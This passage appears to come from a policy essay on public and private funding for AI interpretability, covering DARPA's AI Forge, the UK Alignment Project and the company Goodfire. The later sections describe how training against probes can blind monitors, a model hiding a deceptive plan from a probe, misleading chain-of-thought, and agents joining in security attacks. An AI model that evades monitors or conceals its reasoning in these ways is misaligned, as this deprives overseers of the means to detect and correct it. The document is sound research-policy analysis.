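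The first recommendation led to AI Forge, a programme run by DARPA and NSF in collaboration with CAISI. In January 2026 its organisers brought together eight leading AI companies and AI officers from over 15 military and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. DARPA published the resulting 15 problems in June, five each on interpretability, control and robustness against attack. NSF and DARPA both make a version of the public-good argument for the programme, saying that industry neglects these problems because they have no immediate commercial use. Matthew Marge, the programme's manager, told DARPA's news service that the work needs both the companies' scale and the universities' deep research, and is difficult to do in either place alone.

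Three of the five interpretability problems in AI Forge at least partly concern the inside of a model. The first is scaling up causal explanations so that operators can predict and audit behaviour. The second is automating explanations, since current methods do not scale. The third is about agents and includes reconstructing an agent's internal state. The other two are tracing a failure that develops over many steps *without* access to the internals, and evaluating AI's scientific discoveries. Steering is listed under control instead of interpretability. Even a precise budget for the interpretability part of AI Forge would therefore not show how much went to mechanistic interpretability.

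The programme's grants are small by the standards of AI companies. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* described projects costing $750,000 to $3 million or more, but AI Forge's terms for the first round cap each project at $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads. If the first round funded one project at the limit for every problem, it would cost $22.5 million, including $7.5 million for the five interpretability problems, plus computing, which researchers request separately. This is only an illustration, because neither DARPA's report nor the terms give a total budget.

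In August 2026 the programme's website listed 129 institutions and no active projects. The organisers expect to invite new applications about every six months. Each university can submit only one proposal per round, on one problem, so one such as MIT has to choose among all its groups in all three subjects. The 12-month projects suit research with a clear short-term test, but they fit poorly with the argument that governments should pay for basic knowledge because companies will not wait for it.

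It is also unclear how much access researchers will have to the internals of the newest models. DARPA promises universities access to frontier-scale computing and models, and under the terms applicants estimate the computing or "model credits" they need. Credits normally buy use of a model through its ordinary interface, which does not expose activations. Unless companies offer more, projects on the internals will have to use models with public weights, as academics already do. DARPA tells companies on its *AI Forge* page that taking part would strengthen their credibility in national security and give them the help of talented academics, but these benefits do not oblige them to cooperate.

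### Britain, the EU and the missing total

The UK government acted sooner, though on a broader subject. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched a fund of over £15 million, described in its *Announcing the Alignment Project*. At the AI Impact Summit in early 2026, OpenAI added £5.6 million, and Microsoft and others also contributed. This brought the total to over £27 million for some 60 projects, or about £450,000 each, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund is only partly public, since OpenAI provided about a fifth of the money and the funders listed in the institute's *The Alignment Project* also include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and charities, alongside the Canadian and Australian governments.

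The UK AI Security Institute's agenda, *Interpretability*, is closer to the work in the earlier cases than AI Forge's agenda is. Its research questions include whether lie detectors would still work on more capable models, whether researchers can distinguish an intention to deceive from a simple belief that something is false, and how to steer a model that is hiding its abilities. According to the agenda, current techniques may not work on future models, partly because of their cost, and no method of changing a model's internals while it runs has yet proved reliable enough to be a central technique.

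The fund's future is uncertain. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* told researchers to expect applications to reopen that summer. By August, the institute thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The uncertainty matters because researchers in this field may need several years to find out whether a method works.

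The European Commission opened two calls for research in February 2026, worth a total of €307.3 million. EU4Moldova's *Horizon Europe* (2026) reports that €221.8 million of this is for an initiative that covers trustworthy AI as well as data services, robotics, quantum technologies and photonics. The report gives no separate sum for interpretability.

| Programme | Published sum | What the sum covers |
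|---|---|---|
| AI Forge, US | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first round, no total | Interpretability, control and robustness |
| Alignment Project, UK and partners | Over £27 million | All kinds of alignment research, with money from governments, companies and charities |
| Challenge Fund, UK | £5 million | AI security in general, at up to £200,000 a project |
| Horizon Europe initiative, EU | €221.8 million | Trustworthy AI and several other technologies |

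The UK government announced the Challenge Fund as a way to protect critical systems and prevent misuse, so interpretability research may get little or none of its money.

There is no reliable total for public spending on interpretability, and adding up the table would mislead because the largest sum is for the programme with the broadest subject. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* gives some idea of the scale. It put Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight at about $12 million in a year. Open Philanthropy is the largest charitable funder in the area and Transformer's own main funder. The article also noted that the £15 million for the Alignment Project was much less than the £59 million a British research agency had committed to Safeguarded AI, a programme that seeks mathematical guarantees of safety. A few tens of millions is a lot for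 this kind of research, though tiny beside what companies spend on building AI.

### Would other safety work achieve more?

Barez and colleagues, most of whom have an interest in the field's success, warn that spending too much on interpretability could leave AI less safe overall if it takes money from methods that work better. They advise anyone planning a large investment to estimate first how much safety it would add compared with other uses of the same money, though nobody seems able to do so with any confidence.

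Some of the earlier cases support the critics, because they had remedies that don't require understanding a model's circuits. Better isolation would have prevented the security incidents of 2026, and a little retraining on secure code seemed to correct the misalignment in a version of GPT-4o.

However, companies already have strong reasons to do these things. If a company would fix its test environment anyway, public money for that purpose adds little. A fair comparison is with other work that companies neglect. In a reaction published by IAPS, an AI policy think tank, its researcher Joe O'Brien welcomed the DARPA programme but wanted it to take on other neglected problems too, such as how groups of AI agents interact. That suggestion looks sensible after the incidents of 2026, in which hundreds of agents joined in one attack.

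The best reply to the objection is that models are becoming harder to monitor by reading what they write. If this continues, some of the methods that now look like better value will stop working, and by then it would be too late to start research on interpretability. This justifies funding interpretability as one of several approaches, as AI Forge and the Alignment Project do, but not giving it the higher priority that Bau and colleagues want, at least until internal methods more often find what simpler ones miss.

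### Could a little understanding do harm?

Partial understanding may also make people too confident. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault and an audit finds 60% of such faults, with no false alarms. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are faulty and the audit misses 40, so 40 of the 940 models that pass (about 4.3%) are faulty. An official who believes the audit finds 95% of faults will estimate the risk at about 0.6%. The real risk is nearly eight times as high, and the official may approve a use of AI that would have seemed too dangerous without the audit.

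Barez and colleagues warn that if researchers find no circuit for deception in a transcoder, the original model may still have one. DARPA's report similarly warns that automated explanations could be fluent but false, and lead to "a dangerous sense of over-trust".

This objection is particularly serious for the memo and the Action Plan, which value interpretability because it would allow the government to use AI where mistakes can kill people. If the tools are weaker than officials believe, more funding could increase the danger by removing a good reason for caution. The objection weakens Amodei's argument less, because he mainly wants to find faults in systems that companies are going to build anyway.

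Measuring how often each interpretability tool fails is a good use of public money. A company that sells an interpretable model, or has to decide whether to release one, gains little by publishing its audit's failure rate. A public agency could pay independent teams to plant faults in models, run the tools and publish which faults the tools missed, though planted faults may differ from natural ones. Officials would then at least know whether 60% or 95% was closer to the true figure.

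### Who gains from the recommendations

Most of the leading advocates would benefit if governments took their advice. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI and has a large interpretability team. Export controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, and disclosure rules would call for other companies to publish the sort of policy Anthropic already had. He also opposes mandatory scans, which would have applied to Anthropic's models.

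Bau directs NDIF, the first project his submission names for sustained funding. His co-author Tom McGrath helped found Goodfire, which sells interpretability, and Sarah Schwettmann helped found Transluce, a nonprofit that companies and governments pay to audit models. Universities that call for more federal research money also have a stake in the outcome.

These interests do not make the arguments wrong. Few people understand the subject without working in it, and the submission discloses its authors' positions. Amodei also urged his competitors to invest more, which would reduce any advantage Anthropic had. But claims such as "we are on the verge of cracking interpretability" deserve more scrutiny when they come from someone whose company would profit if officials and customers believed them.

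Funders can limit the problem by having people with no stake in a method choose the projects, and by paying for tests that the method could fail. AI Forge also expects its projects to release their results under permissive open-source licences, so that critics can check the code. It cannot require companies to release their models this way, so outsiders still need a company's permission to verify its claims about the inside of the newest Claude or GPT.

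## Goodfire and the growth of private investment

By the time DARPA published its research problems for AI Forge, private investors had put more than $200 million into Goodfire, the San Francisco interpretability company behind the recent neuron research. Goodfire sells tools for inspecting and changing models, and uses the same tools to look for scientific discoveries inside them. In 2026 OpenAI considered buying it. Companies are evidently willing to pay for interpretability, but much of what Goodfire sells helps make models better, and it is less clear who will pay to find out whether a model is safe.

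### Three rounds of funding

Two of Goodfire's founders, Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, had worked together at a recruiting-software company. The third, Tom McGrath, had started DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) describes Goodfire as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law consider a stated public purpose as well as profit.

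| Date | Round | Sum raised | Lead investor | Announced valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Seed | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | None |
| April 2025 | Series A | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | None |
| February 2026 | Series B | $150 million | B Capital | $1.25 billion |

Anthropic took part in the Series A. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) calls this Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Anthropic already had an indirect connection to Goodfire, because Menlo's seed investment came from the Anthology Fund, which the two firms run together. According to AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest*, Anthropic put in $1 million, also through the fund. The two accounts therefore disagree about whether Anthropic invested directly. An investment of $1 million would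 be 2% of the round and would buy less than 2% of the company.

Anthropic's support probably helped Goodfire more than its investment did. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

The new investors in 2026 included Salesforce's venture fund and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, according to Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation to Design Models* (2026). If the $1.25 billion valuation included the $150 million raised, the Series B investors bought 12% of the company.

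### OpenAI's approach

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer of 2026. OpenAI's staff were then trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. A companion newsletter, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, reported that the talks were about an acquisition or a partnership. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, who argues that most neurons are readable.

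At a $5 billion valuation, a 12% stake would have been worth $600 million, four times what the Series B investors had paid less than a year before. But nobody completed a deal at that valuation, so it is weaker evidence of Goodfire's value than the $1.25 billion at which investors bought shares.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable some other way. That could mean more useful to the world or worth more to its shareholders, and Mowshowitz leaves readers to judge the motive.

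In the German technology press, Seyfferth (2026) summarised the report of the talks on 16 November in *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire für über 5 Mrd*. On the same day, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would work inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Transluce's published terms do not include such access. OpenAI says its own researchers are the primary audience for Goodfire's findings, though Goodfire will publish some of them as the work goes on.

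Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. An assessment is hard to call independent if its main purpose is to help the customer improve its models. Still, as an independent company, Goodfire is free to work for OpenAI's competitors, which it might not have been able to do after a sale.

### What customers buy

Goodfire's first platform, Ember, let customers read and change a model's internal features. Its successor, Silico, includes an AI agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments on a customer's model, according to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*. Silico's customers therefore have to decide how much to trust explanations written by another AI system.

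Silico costs companies $1,000 per user per month, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to a podcast interview with Balsam. Research projects staffed by Goodfire's own engineers can easily cost seven figures. A $1 million project costs about as much as a year of Silico for 83 people, and two-thirds of the $1.5 million limit on a first-round AI Forge project.

Goodfire's work for customers includes detecting personal information in several languages for Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*. The company has also helped a robotics team trace unstable behaviour to particular features in its model.

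Goodfire's scientific work starts from the idea that a model trained on biological data may have learned something biologists don't know. Researchers find the features that drive the model's predictions, work out what they correspond to in the data, and test whether the pattern holds elsewhere. McGrath had earlier helped extract new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing program, and teach them to a grandmaster. Goodfire says in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it has used this approach on a model built by the company Prima Mente to identify a new class of biomarkers, or measurable signs, for detecting Alzheimer's disease.

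Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many tasks). Its importance depends on how well the biomarkers work in new patients. Scientific work has an advantage over most safety work because a laboratory can check the answer without trusting the interpretation of the model.

### Training a model to make fewer things up

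Goodfire's best-known result on language models concerns hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up. The company's *Understand and debug your AI model* reports that interpretability-guided training cut hallucinations in one model by 58%, with no loss on standard benchmarks. Goodfire published the research in February 2026 as *Features as Rewards*.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person, a program or another model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Here, a reading of the model's internals supplies part of the score. A simple version would be

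reward = usefulness of the answer − λ × p

where p is a probe's estimate of the probability that a statement is false, and λ sets how heavily to penalise it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a confident answer scores 1 for usefulness, the probe puts p at 0.8, and λ is 2. The reward is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. An answer that admits uncertainty might score only 0.5 for usefulness, but with p at 0.1 its reward is 0.3. Training would then favour the second answer.

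Another language model could judge the statements instead, but Goodfire says its own method costs about one-ninetieth as much per intervention. A large saving is plausible because a probe needs so little computation. If a judge cost 0.9 cents per intervention, a million interventions would cost $9,000 with the judge and $100 with the probe. This comparison does not show that the probe is more accurate than a good judge.

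The significance of a percentage like this also depends on what else changed. Suppose a model makes 900 true statements and 100 false ones. A 58% cut leaves 42 false statements. If the model still makes all 900 true ones, its error rate falls from 10% to about 4.5%. If it becomes more cautious and makes only 450 true statements, the error rate falls only to about 8.5%. The unchanged benchmark scores are reassuring, although benchmarks with short questions might not show that a model now omits useful details from long answers.

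### Small sums beside the rest of AI

Goodfire's three rounds total $207 million. Most other available figures are estimates or cover more than interpretability. When Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March 2025, it said it would use some of the money to deepen its interpretability research, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*, but the announcement didn't specify how much. For comparison, Tom's Hardware put the 2025 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at about $410 billion.

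| Item | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, all three rounds | $207 million | The company's announcements |
| Anthropic's funding round of March 2025 | $3.5 billion, of which interpretability gets an unknown part | The company's announcement |
| Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight | About $12 million in a year | Transformer |
| People working on reverse-engineering in 2025 | The equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers | Shallow Review's estimate |
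| Capital spending by the four companies in 2025 | About $410 billion | Tom's Hardware |

At the 2025 rate, those four companies spent about as much every four and a half hours as Goodfire has raised in total. Goodfire's Series B alone equaled more than 12 years of Open Philanthropy's spending at the rate in the table. The comparison with grants is inexact because a grant may pay only for research, while Goodfire's investors are also paying for sales staff and biology projects, and their money has to last several years.

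As a rough guide to the whole field's size, reverse-engineering would cost $100 million to $200 million a year if each of Shallow Review's 100 to 200 researchers cost $1 million, including computing. That is at most one dollar for every $2,000 of the four companies' capital spending. The $1 million is an assumption, and the headcount leaves out much of the work on probes and steering. The two totals also overlap, because capital spending includes some of the chips that interpretability researchers use.

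The gap is enormous on any reasonable assumptions, but we can't infer from it how much interpretability research would be enough, because building a data centre takes far more money than studying the model running in it. It matters more whether people with good ideas go without funding, and whether the funded work is what's needed for safety.

### Will the market pay for safety?

Goodfire's investors expect demand to grow because customers want models they can rely on. Deng cites a 2024 McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one bad consequence of unintended model behaviour. Yanda Erlich of B Capital, which led the Series B, says that in his previous job he watched thousands of machine-learning teams track their experiments without understanding why their models behaved as they did. On this view, governments don't need to pay for interpretability, because anyone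 who can make models more reliable will find buyers.

Both pieces of evidence come from people with something to sell. OpenAI's interest is more persuasive, because OpenAI already has interpretability researchers and still considered paying billions for more. Its interest also shows how quickly an incident can create demand. A company that has just had to explain a break-in has a reason to want better tools, even if investigators learned most of what they know about it from transcripts.

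However, a company pays for safety only up to the harm it expects to bear. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would cost its developer $100 million and everybody else $1 billion. A tool that removed the risk would be worth $1 million to the developer and $11 million to society. If the tool costs $5 million, the developer won't buy it. Liability laws could narrow the difference by making the developer pay for more of the damage, but only up to the value of everything the company owns.

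Debugging is also easier to sell than safety audits. If a model makes things up, the customer can count its errors before and after Goodfire's work and decide whether the work was worth the price. But when a safety audit finds no problems, the customer can't easily tell whether the model is safe or the audit was poor. Careful auditors may therefore lose business to cheaper ones, especially if the developer mainly wants permission to release its model.

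Another concern is secrecy, because a customer that pays seven figures for an analysis of its model will usually want to keep the details from its competitors. If Goodfire found the same dangerous fault in two customers' models, it might not be free to warn a third.

Goodfire's record is better than this argument implies. It published its neuron research in enough detail for an outsider to repeat one of the main tests. Its research list for June 2026 includes a method for monitoring whether a model suspects it is being tested, which is close to what safety auditors need. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the company also plans to offer safety researchers special prices and grants to use Silico. But all of this depends on the company's goodwill and on investors who have so far been patient.

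The market will probably supply good debugging tools without government help. It is much less likely to supply independent checks that a developer might fail, so the case for public funding is stronger for those checks.

### Does it also make AI more powerful?

Some of Goodfire's research on reasoning models is useful for both safety and efficiency. Its researchers used probes to find cases where a model seemed to have settled on its final answer but kept writing reasoning anyway. People who monitor models by reading their chain of thought may therefore be reading some text that doesn't reflect the model's actual reasoning. Developers can also use the probes to decide when to stop the model early, which Goodfire reports saved up to 68% of tokens with minimal loss of accuracy. At the maximum saving, a developer could generate about three times as many answers for the same money.

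Critics of dual-use research object that work like this speeds up development of the systems it is meant to make safer. Goodfire's stated aim is AI that is both safe and powerful, and in its press release it places itself among companies seeking breakthroughs in training that the largest laboratories have neglected. The company also reports that feeding a materials-design model's internals back into the model produced about 30% more viable candidate materials.

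A cheap discovery about training could make hardware across the industry more productive, so Goodfire could affect the pace of AI even though its influence might seem tiny next to $410 billion of capital spending. The stronger case for its work is that reliability is part of safety, and people who depend on a model's medical advice are better off if it makes fewer things up. How the benefits compare with the risks depends on the discovery. A method for reducing hallucinations seems worth having, while a method that extracts new biological knowledge could help someone design a treatment or a weapon. In the podcast interview, Balsam discussed the danger of AI-assisted pandemics and the steps Goodfire takes to prevent misuse of its platform.

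The other objection, more specific to interpretability, is that Goodfire's use of internal readings in training could make interpretability less useful as an independent check. Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* describes a debate among safety researchers about this. As we have seen, a model could learn to move a deceptive plan to where a probe can't read it, but training can also make a probe unreliable without the model learning to hide anything.

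Suppose a model makes 100 false statements and a probe detects 80 of them. Training on the probe removes those 80. The model is now much more truthful, but the probe's detection rate has fallen from 80% to zero, because it detects none of the 20 false statements that remain. A developer who relied on the same probe afterwards would conclude that the model had stopped making false statements.

This is manageable for hallucinations because people can check a sample of statements against reliable sources, but for deception there may be no other source to consult. Training against a deception probe is therefore much riskier than training against a hallucination probe, although the mathematics is the same.

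Developers can reduce the risk by taking the readings from a frozen copy of the original model while it processes the new model's answers. The model in training can't lower those readings by rearranging its own activations, so it has to change what it writes. It could still learn to write falsehoods that the frozen copy treats as true. Developers can also use interpretability to choose training data instead of scoring answers. Goodfire is working on a method it calls predictive data debugging, which tries to identify the concepts a set of training examples will affect so that developers can remove bad examples before training begins. This method doesn't directly reward the model for avoiding a probe.

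Balsam responds to the critics, in The Cognitive Revolution's summary, that he is reasonably optimistic about monitoring but thinks developers will ultimately have no choice but to control what models learn during training. He also thinks some training techniques are likely enough to cause problems that developers should avoid them. Goodfire argues that the usual approach, in which developers supply data and watch a few overall measurements, already produces "bizarre failures". Refusing to use models' internals during training would not eliminate those failures.

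That is a good reason to research such methods, and one of them, preventive steering, has worked against emergent misalignment. It is a weaker reason to use them on the most capable models before anyone has shown that separate monitors still work afterwards. Commercial pressure makes it harder to keep monitoring separate from training, because a probe that finds a fault can also readily be used to train the model to remove it. Goodfire's work at OpenAI covers both monitoring and debugging, so someone there will have to decide which readings to keep out of training.
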